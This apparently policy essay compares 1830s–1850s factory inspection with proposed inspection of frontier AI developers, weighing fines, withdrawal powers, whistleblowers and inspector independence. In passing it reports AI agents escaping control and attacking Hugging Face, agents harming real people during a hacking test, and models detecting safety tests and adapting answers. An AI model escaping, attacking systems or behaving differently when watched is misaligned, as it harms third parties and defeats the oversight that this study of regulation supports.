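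SB 53's protection against retaliation is narrow and may not cover an engineer who works on training or a contractor who sees something alarming in a log. Anonymity is also harder to keep than it was at Earby, where many workers could have written the letter about the children in the latrines. At an AI company, only five people might know about a dangerous test result, and the company's systems may record who opened the file.

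Even so, an AI inspectorate could use a tip much as Horner did, to decide where to look. An employee could tell the AI Office which week's logs to request, and the Office could then rely on the logs without naming the employee. Embedded assessors could also routinely interview many employees, so that talking to one of them would not attract attention. The highest assurance level in Brundage and colleagues' scheme includes bounties for revealing secret computing or theft. The informer's reward of 1831 failed because £5 or £10 could not replace a lost livelihood, and a bounty for an AI engineer would have to be very large to make up for a lost career in a small industry.

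### Which AI rules can an outsider check?

Each of the factory inspectors' main sources has a counterpart in AI.

| Factory source | AI counterpart | Main weakness at present |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the mill | Embedded assessors | The company agrees to the visit and limits its scope |
| Registers | Technical documents, logs and computing records | The developer keeps them |
| Workers' tips | Protected reports by staff | Small teams make informants easy to identify |
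| Accident notices | Incident reports | Narrow definitions |
| Inspectors' published reports | Assessors' published reports | The company can redact evidence |

Outsiders can check compliance with a few AI rules without the developer's help. Anyone can see whether a company has published its safety plan, and a customer can test whether a released model refuses to explain how to make a weapon. Victims may notice a break-in to their computer systems, though they may not know that an AI agent was responsible. A large data centre is easy to see, as a mill lit at night was, but nobody can tell from the road whether it is training a new model or serving customers.

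The rules that matter most before a release are much harder to check from outside. Outsiders cannot see how well a company guards its weights, whether staff are already using an untested model, or whether managers ignored a bad result. They also cannot confirm that customers are now using the same model an auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors record a statistical signature of the tested model and compare it with the deployed one, a check similar to the surgeons' duplicate certificates.

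Computing thresholds, like the old limit on each worker's hours, are hard to check because they depend on a total. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which someone has to add up from the developer's records. Relay systems had made each factory worker's total hours impossible to check, so Parliament made the limits enforceable by fixing a closing time. An AI law could similarly forbid a company's staff to use a new model for their work until the regulator had received a test report. An inspector could then compare the date the report arrived with the model's first day of use in the company's logs, and an employee could spot a breach without understanding the tests.

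Such a rule would delay useful work on harmless models, and a company could satisfy it with a worthless report, much as children once brought Horner school vouchers from a teacher who could not read. Developers also improve their models in small steps, so the law would have to specify how large a change makes a model new. Some companies would probably keep their changes just below that threshold, much as mill owners ran their engines ten minutes late.

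## What happens to an AI developer that breaks the rules, and who protects the inspector from pressure?

The European Union can fine a frontier AI developer billions of euros and press it to withdraw a model. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York will soon be able to seek similar penalties. No authority seems to have imposed any of these penalties by early December 2026. Most of the officials who inspect developers work for ministers or other politicians, who can replace them, cut their budgets or change their task.

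### What a maximum fine would cost

The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the AI Act's fining rule, sets a maximum fine of 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. €15 million is therefore the maximum for companies with a turnover below €500 million, such as a young developer that spends heavily on training but sells little. The Commission must find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and must hear its answer before deciding. Like a factory inspector before 1844, the Commission both accuses the company and sets the fine. But a mill owner could appeal only over forgery, while the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine on a developer.

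California's SB 53 lets the state attorney general ask a court for up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety plan. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York legislature passed maximums ten times as high, but its leaders accepted the lower ones to get the governor's signature. The White House Accord sets no penalty, and Britain's AI Security Institute has no statute to enforce.

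*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that 3 per cent of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, which implies yearly revenue of at least €300 billion. The table uses that revenue figure for the modern laws. For the 1833 Act, it uses the yearly sales of Nassau Senior's imagined cotton mill, £115,000.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who decides | Share of yearly sales |
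|---|---|---|---|
| Factory Act 1833 | £20 | One inspector or magistrate | 0.017% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | European Commission | 3% |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A court | 0.0003% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | A court | 0.0003% |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | A court | 0.0009% |

As a share of sales, New York's maximum penalty for a repeat violation is about as large for Alphabet as the usual £1 fine was for the mill, and that fine was too low to stop owners from overworking children. The state penalties are a larger share of revenue for smaller firms. SB 53's fines apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and for a company just above that line, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue.

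Companies will discount a large fine if they think the Commission will never impose it. But even a 1 per cent chance of paying €9 billion has an expected cost of €90 million, about a hundred times the cost of a certain $1 million fine.

The EU has also avoided a mistake in the 1833 Act, whose maximum fine for obstructing an inspector was half the ordinary maximum. A developer that withholds documents or refuses access to a model faces the same 3 per cent limit on fines as one that breaks the safety rules. Article 101 does not reduce the limit for these failures, although Christoph gives it as 1 per cent.

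### Taking a model off the market

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is formally a request, a company that refuses can face the 3 per cent fine. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but a withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate".

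The AI Office can talk to the developer first. If the developer offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Factory inspectors made a cruder bargain in 1862, when they dropped most of their charges against occupiers who agreed to pay costs. The European bargain at least requires the developer to change what it does.

A withdrawal could hurt a developer more than most fines, much as Victorian railway companies feared a delayed opening. But the developer could still use the model internally, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and people who had already downloaded a model's weights would still have them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not give officials even the power to order a withdrawal.

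### The first cases

The European Commission calls informal talks with developers "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Developers of the riskiest models received extra questions. Before the requests, Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative.

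The lack of fines after four months does not show that the Office is timid. The EU's rules for very large online platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months. Christoph notes that none of the early platform cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025.

A slow start still has drawbacks. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 高 (2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a corporate blog post" and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

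California has gone further, although apparently through an older legal route. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the break-in in August. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he served OpenAI with a legal demand for evidence in late September. He sued in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

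The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations. The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53, perhaps partly because SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident did not cover the break-in.

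California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on what the court counts as one violation. Counting the whole attack as one violation would limit OpenAI's penalty, just as the 1833 rule of one penalty a day limited the penalties for large mills.

The complaint also relies on OpenAI's public assurances that it ran its tests under strict control. If that argument succeeds, voluntary promises may carry some legal risk. A company that advertised an independent audit under the White House Accord and then hired a pliant auditor might have to defend its claim in court.

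### Developers for and against inspection

AI developers have disagreed about regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, while Anthropic concluded that an amended version would probably do more good than harm. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Both companies supported the RAISE Act after New York weakened it, but they also called for a federal law.

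They and their allies have also spent money on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours AI regulation.

Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules and also expect to gain from them, like the mill owners who favoured inspection in 1833. A developer that already pays for extensive testing would gain if its rivals had to pay too. That motive is a reason to check whether smaller developers could comply with a rule, though it does not make the rule bad.

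The companies' most ambitious goal has been a federal law overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state regulation. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July 2026 Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which would provide for federal oversight of frontier AI.

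Senators discussed a bigger exchange. Their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the November elections.

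On the day Trump and the six companies signed their voluntary accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, cites Warner's office in reporting that Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected. Earlier that month the Senate had blocked a Republican bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Neither defeat shows how many senators would have voted against the bills.

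There are better reasons for a single national law than the companies' self-interest. Without one, fifty states could each demand a different audit from the few organisations able to carry one out. Steamboat inspection in the United States improved only after Congress took it away from local appointees, but Congress had a federal service ready to replace them. If Congress overrides state laws before creating an AI inspectorate, California will lose its powers without any other body gaining them.

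This was one worry behind a letter that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations sent to senators on 16 September (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory independent audits, safety standards set by the government, and freedom for states to go further than Congress. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic have placed on their own evaluators support that point.

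### Should a developer need permission to release a model?

Some supporters of inspection want a regulator to approve each frontier model, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. According to his office (2026), Senator Warner compared mandatory tests before release to safety standards for drugs and cars. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a company has to run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether it may go ahead. Victorian railway inspectors, who could postpone the opening of a line, ran a simple version of this system.

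The combination gives a regulator more influence than a fine does. A company tests more thoroughly because the regulator probably demands stronger evidence than the company's own managers would. It also has a reason to behave well between applications, since it will soon need approval for its next product. AI developers release new models every few months, so they would need the regulator's goodwill almost constantly.

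But Carpenter and Ezell warn that drug approval depends on conditions that frontier AI often fails to meet. The last column of the table applies their conditions to AI in late 2026.

| Condition | In medicine | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule | Weak: developers and customers keep changing models |
| Known companies | A sponsor applies for approval | Good for the largest developers, weaker for those who modify their models |
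| Measurable risks | Known harms, such as liver damage | Weak for rare or new dangers |
| Visible testing | Registered clinical trials | Weak without access to the company |
| Visible development | Hard to sell a new drug secretly | Mixed: a data centre is visible, but its purpose is not |
| A manageable industry | Few companies treat any one disease | Good while few companies can afford to compete |

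The third condition is the hardest to meet. Researchers running a drug trial can count how many patients suffer liver damage and estimate the rate among future patients. Nobody has a comparable sample of AI models that tried to escape human control. A regulator could reject almost every model because no developer could prove its model safe, or approve almost every model because no test had found a danger. Either way, the public would learn little from an approval.

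Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. They expect better tests and experience with other rules to solve some of these problems, and they point out that medicine's testing standards developed alongside its regulation.

Opponents of regulation argue more broadly that any firm rule written now will be wrong. The EU gave them some evidence when it passed the AI Act in 2024 and then, before the main duties for high-risk uses could apply, postponed them to December 2027 or later. The Home Office's reversals over mill shafts are an older example. A bad AI rule could also do lasting harm if developers designed their products around it.

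The history of the factory Acts supports only part of this argument. The 1833 Act had many faults, but it created inspectors who saw those faults every week and reported them, and Parliament corrected most of them in 1844. If Parliament had waited without appointing inspectors, it would have learned much less. Eleven years would be far too long for AI, so a law should let the regulator change technical standards without new legislation.

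Some American bills would have the government test models without requiring developers to get its approval before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* describes an earlier Warner bill under which developers would give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. Developers that did not comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the agency could only advise the developer about what it found, and calls the result "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime".

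Another, tougher Senate bill would ban the release of advanced models whose developers had not joined a federal testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. That minimum is only about a thousandth of Alphabet's daily revenue, but the total would grow each day until the company complied.

Requiring developers to give inspectors access for a short period looks like the best starting point. It needs no agreed definition of a safe model, and it would give officials the experience to write one. Its main weakness is that an agency that can only advise could find a serious danger and be unable to stop the release. Letting the agency delay a release for a fixed period, with a quick appeal to a court, would reduce that risk without requiring proof that every model is safe.

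### Who can replace the inspector?

The first factory inspectors had no legal protection against dismissal, and most of today's AI officials have little more.

| Body | Who chooses and can replace the head | Who controls the budget | Who usually learns of findings first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The science department, DSIT | DSIT and the Treasury | Ministers and the developer |
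| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Commerce Department | Congress and the Commerce Department | The government and the developer |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The Commission, within the EU budget | The Commission, then the company before any fine |
| California attorney general | Voters | The legislature and governor | The public, if the case goes to court |

Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the enforcement powers to the Commission, which entrusts the work to the AI Office but can reorganise it. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the companies are based, so a commissioner could hesitate to impose a justified fine for reasons unrelated to AI. In December 2025 the US government showed that it would put pressure on European regulators when it barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's platform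 law, from entering the country.

Ministers have already changed what inspectors do. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work. In June the US Commerce Secretary turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and competitiveness. Neither government needed a vote, because neither body had a mandate in statute. Elected governments are entitled to set priorities, and concentrating on security may have helped the British institute attract money.

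Governments can also weaken an inspectorate by understaffing it. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models as small, and cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A levy on developers, fixed by law for several years, would protect the budget better than an annual grant. The legislature would have to set the rate, since companies could otherwise threaten to withhold the money.

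Electing enforcers protects them from dismissal by ministers but exposes them to pressure from campaign spending. No minister can dismiss California's attorney general for suing OpenAI, but he has to win elections, and the AI industry has shown that it will spend heavily on them. Even unelected inspectors can lose their jobs through elections. Florence Kelley was not on the ballot, but she lost her post in Illinois after her governor lost an election.

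It would be safer to appoint the head of the inspectorate for a fixed term and let ministers remove them only for misconduct or incapacity, and only after publishing the reasons. This would be easier to set up in Britain or the EU than in the United States, where the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials from removal by the president. It would also protect a lazy inspector such as James Stuart, so the head would have to be required to report regularly on what the office had inspected and how it had handled offences.

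### Should an AI inspector campaign in public?

The factory record suggests that the people who decide cases need to be independent, as well as the inspectors. Horner kept his post but still depended on often hostile magistrates for convictions. An AI inspector with a secure job would achieve little if every penalty needed the approval of a minister who was also seeking investment from the developer. The EU's right of appeal to a court protects companies against unfair fines, but it doesn't help when the Commission decides not to impose a fine that is justified.

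Job security for inspectors does not stop a legislature from weakening the law. After mill owners failed to remove the inspector Leonard Horner, they got Parliament to narrow the duty to fence machinery in 1856. AI developers who wanted to weaken inspection would probably also try to change the law, because amending a statute attracts less attention than dismissing a respected official.

Publicity helped to protect Horner, but his leaks to newspapers and outspoken reports may also have harmed his office. Once a public quarrel had begun, owners could present each prosecution as part of a campaign, and their friends in Parliament could claim to be restraining a partisan official. Even Sir George Grey, who refused to dismiss him, told him to moderate his reports. By contrast, the railway inspectors built their authority through careful decisions and kept the companies' cooperation.

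The criticism has some merit, but Horner's publicity was probably not the main cause of the 1856 defeat. The owners could cite the cost of fencing and Fairbairn's engineering advice, and a quieter inspector would have faced the same lobby with fewer allies. The railway inspectors also had an easier task, because passengers and newspapers noticed train crashes without an inspector's help.

An AI inspectorate could keep most of the benefit of publicity by making it routine. The law could require the inspectorate to publish a report of its findings every six months, list the requests that developers had refused, and send the report to the legislature and ministers at the same time. Developers could check a draft for trade secrets and factual errors but could not delay publication beyond a fixed date. The inspector would then have less need to brief journalists, and a minister who wanted a finding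 removed would have to ask the legislature to change the law.

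## Where does the comparison between mills and AI developers fail?

Frontier AI developers are far fewer than mills were, which makes them easier to inspect. Most of the other differences make inspection harder. Officials have to judge risks that nobody can measure well, in models that change every few months and can often detect tests. In several of these respects, AI developers resemble banks and nuclear power plants more than mills, and governments already monitor both continuously.

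### A handful of companies

Each factory official of 1833 was responsible for about 350 mills, so visits had to be brief. There are only half a dozen leading AI developers, so a government could give each one a permanent team. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American banking groups. Teams of that size for six developers would need 90 to 120 people, about as many as the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). A permanent team would also avoid the problem Horner faced when news of his visits travelled ahead of him.

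The small number of AI firms is on the whole a clear advantage, but it has drawbacks. Horner could prosecute 114 owners without endangering the cotton trade, but an official who stopped one leading developer would disrupt a large part of the industry, and ministers might not allow it. Inspectors also have fewer firms to compare, whereas factory inspectors could compare a mill with those in other districts that had already fenced their shafts. Officials with access to all six developers could still compare their methods, and Wills suggests that they could spread the best safety practices from one to another.

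### Judging a risk

After 1853, a factory inspector who found a twelve-year-old at a machine at seven in the evening needed only the child's age and the time to identify a violation. An AI inspector may have to decide whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and access to the company's files may not settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also uncertain about it. A mill owner who falsified his register knew he was breaking the law, but a developer may not know whether its model is dangerous.

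Factory law sometimes required judgement as well. Owners, engineers and inspectors argued for years about whether shafts near the ceiling were dangerous. This example isn't very reassuring, because the inspectors lost much of the argument in 1856.

Wills would give officials discretion to start with informal advice and escalate to requiring changes or delaying a release. He accepts that officials might use this discretion arbitrarily, and that companies might not know how to comply. His full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore reserves supervision for cases where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim. The mills didn't need supervision for working hours by that test, because a fixed closing time worked better than an official's opinion. An AI law should likewise use fixed rules where it can and leave discretion for the rest.

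### Disasters that have not happened

Factory inspectors recorded more than 2,000 accidents in a single half-year in the 1850s. The worst harms people fear from AI have not happened, and experts disagree about how likely they are. Without a record of such harms, it is very hard to show that inspection prevents them. Suppose each of six developers has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance of ten years without a disaster is then 55 per cent. If inspectors halved the risk, it would rise to 74 per cent. A decade without a disaster would be more likely than not either way, and a minister who wanted to cut the inspectors' budget could say they had never prevented anything.

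But smaller failures happen often enough to study. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AI agents took sustained action against real people during a test of hacking ability, and that several organisations had similar incidents. Officials could record such failures and check whether developers fixed the causes. Fewer small failures would be encouraging, though a disaster might have a different cause.

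The same incident suggests that an AI inspection can itself hurt people, a danger mill inspectors never had to consider. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. After the incident, it paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened the controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By the start of October it could resume most of its evaluations. An AI inspectorate will need its own safety rules and someone outside it to check that it follows them.

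### Keeping up with the models

Mills changed between 1833 and 1844, but a limit on a child's hours meant the same thing in both years. AI models can change substantially between one half-yearly inspection report and the next. METR measures their progress by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled human would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it roughly triples in six months and grows tenfold in a year.

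Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He compares them with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. He estimates that the trend implied that by September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

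Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that AI will soon take over whole research projects, but they are less reassuring about safety, because an attacker can try many times and may need to succeed only once. Inspectors therefore have to know what a model can do occasionally as well as what it does reliably. Inspectors also can't count on progress slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration.

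Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, even without a leap in the models' abilities, because developers keep adjusting the models and the software around them. They propose that every finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one stops being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after a major release or incident. A permanent team could do this much more easily than visiting inspectors. Rapid change still makes inspection harder, and it is a strong argument against relying on visits.

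### Secrets and borders

AI developers have a stronger case for secrecy than mill owners did. Mill owners had trade secrets, and the government restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843 to protect the technology, yet it let inspectors into every mill. But someone who steals a model's weights has the working product, and a leaked training method could help every rival move faster. Anthropic described its cuts to METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

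Naam calls those cuts irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress, and he notes that OpenAI has published detailed internal data. OpenAI's example suggests that a developer can reveal a good deal about its use of AI without giving away its methods, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic could have published everything it cut. METR says some of the missing evidence was hard even to describe without revealing it.

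Inspectors can see a company's secrets without publishing them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle to informing the public than to inspection.

Moving abroad is also easier for a developer than it was for a mill owner. The manufacturer who told Nassau Senior that he was preparing to move to the Tyrol would have had to leave his buildings and workers behind, but a developer can copy its model weights to another country in hours. It would still have to obey the law wherever it sold its models, as foreign developers that sell in the EU must. But it could avoid inspection of models it uses only internally by training and running them in a country without inspectors. Preventing that would take agreements between governments,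 which the factory inspectors never needed.

### Staff with shares

Mill workers who reported illegal hours were often working those hours themselves. Employees of an AI company are rarely the people most at risk from its models, and many own shares that could lose value if an official delayed a release. Confidentiality agreements may also discourage them from reporting problems. OpenAI's exit documents once let it cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise it. The company dropped those terms in May 2024, after they became public, and said it had never used them.

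AI staff have less reason to fear losing their jobs than mill workers did, because experienced researchers are scarce and several companies want them. AI staff can also explain technical evidence that an inspector might miss. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will be able to speak to employees directly. A worried employee may therefore not have to approach a government office.

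It is hard to say whether mill workers or AI developers' employees make better informants. A law could make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against anyone who reports to an inspector, but it could not remove an employee's interest in the share price. Inspectors should probably seek out former employees who have sold their shares.

### Models that recognise a test

Mill machinery ran the same way whoever was watching, though some owners posted lookouts. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may give the answers its testers expect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that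 it might be in a test of its behaviour.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't prove that it behaved differently, but testers can't easily rule that out. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though bad behaviour still counts. Safety precautions can make this worse, because a test sealed off from the outside world is less like ordinary use.

When mill owners prepared for a visit, factory inspectors looked for evidence beyond what they saw that day, and AI inspectors can do the same. They can examine records of a model's ordinary work, which are far more detailed than any mill register. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. An inspector can check whether the company monitors every use of a model, or how it responded to the last warning, without testing the model.

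This is a good answer, but it works only if people can recognise misbehaviour in the records. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Inspectors should not treat either tests or records as sufficient. The history of the factory inspectorates offers no solution to this problem, so it is probably the most serious failure of the comparison.

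### Tools from the companies under inspection

A developer's records are too large for people to read in full, so inspectors will need AI to search them. S&P Global describes similar tools that can sort large amounts of data and pick out unusual patterns for financial supervisors, but it finds that shortages of data, skilled staff and computing infrastructure have slowed their adoption. AI companies and researchers now commonly use one model to monitor another.

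AI is less useful so far for deciding what to inspect. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have improved most at work that a computer can mark automatically, such as coding. Given how quickly models are improving, this limitation may not last long.

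The best AI tools for inspection come from the companies under inspection. A developer's model might miss a fault it shares with the model it is checking, and the developer could withdraw access during a dispute. The Act of 1844 dealt with a simple version of this problem by requiring mills to keep time by a public clock. AI inspectors could use a rival developer's model or one they run themselves, and plant known faults in the records to test whether the model finds them. With those precautions, AI tools should make inspection easier, and a small staff could not keep up without them.

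### Banks or nuclear power plants?

| | Large banks | Nuclear power plants | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the United States | 8 in the Federal Reserve's top group in 2014 | 54 | About half a dozen |
| Common measures of risk | Capital, cash reserves, likely losses | Estimated chance of damage to the reactor core | None that experts agree on |
| Who watches | Dedicated teams of officials | Officials stationed at the plant | Outside assessors, by agreement |
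| Can officials stop the activity? | Yes | Yes | Not in the United States |

Nuclear power is a closer match than mills for the kind of harm AI could cause, because a disaster would be rare and extremely serious. But a reactor stays in one place, and engineers know most of the ways it can fail. Nuclear inspectors are also easier to hire. Stein and colleagues put a nuclear cybersecurity analyst's salary at $122,000, well below the most that AISI pays.

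A nuclear plant also needs a licence to operate. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing of AI models. According to the Hoover Institution, the order explicitly states that it should not be read as authorising compulsory licensing. A nuclear-style system would therefore need a new law.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the banking precedent, and in September he compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. The no-veto terms Anthropic announced a month later strengthened METR's right to publish but gave it no power to make the company change anything. A bank cannot make its supervisors leave, so the precedent supports officials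 with legal powers much better than it supports Anthropic's arrangement.

Funding is another difference. Banks commonly pay fees to a regulator, which then chooses the supervisors. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Each sum is more than twice what AISI would spend in that time at its 2025–26 budget. Anthropic itself chose Accenture, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

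Some critics reject the banking model. *Experts Everywhere* (2026) agrees that a body like the Food and Drug Administration would suit AI badly, but doubts that another group of government experts would do any better. The record of bank supervision gives this view some support. American supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but didn't make the bank fix them in time. That failure is a stronger reason to give supervisors deadlines for acting on what they find than to do without them, since outsiders would have known even less about the bank.

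Bank supervision is the better model for inspectors' daily work, because an AI developer's risks, like a bank's, lie largely in records and decisions that change constantly. Nuclear regulation is the better model for the power to stop something dangerous. But bank and nuclear regulators have had decades to develop their methods, and the firms they regulate have long accepted inspection. The first factory inspectors had neither advantage, and the first AI inspectors won't either.
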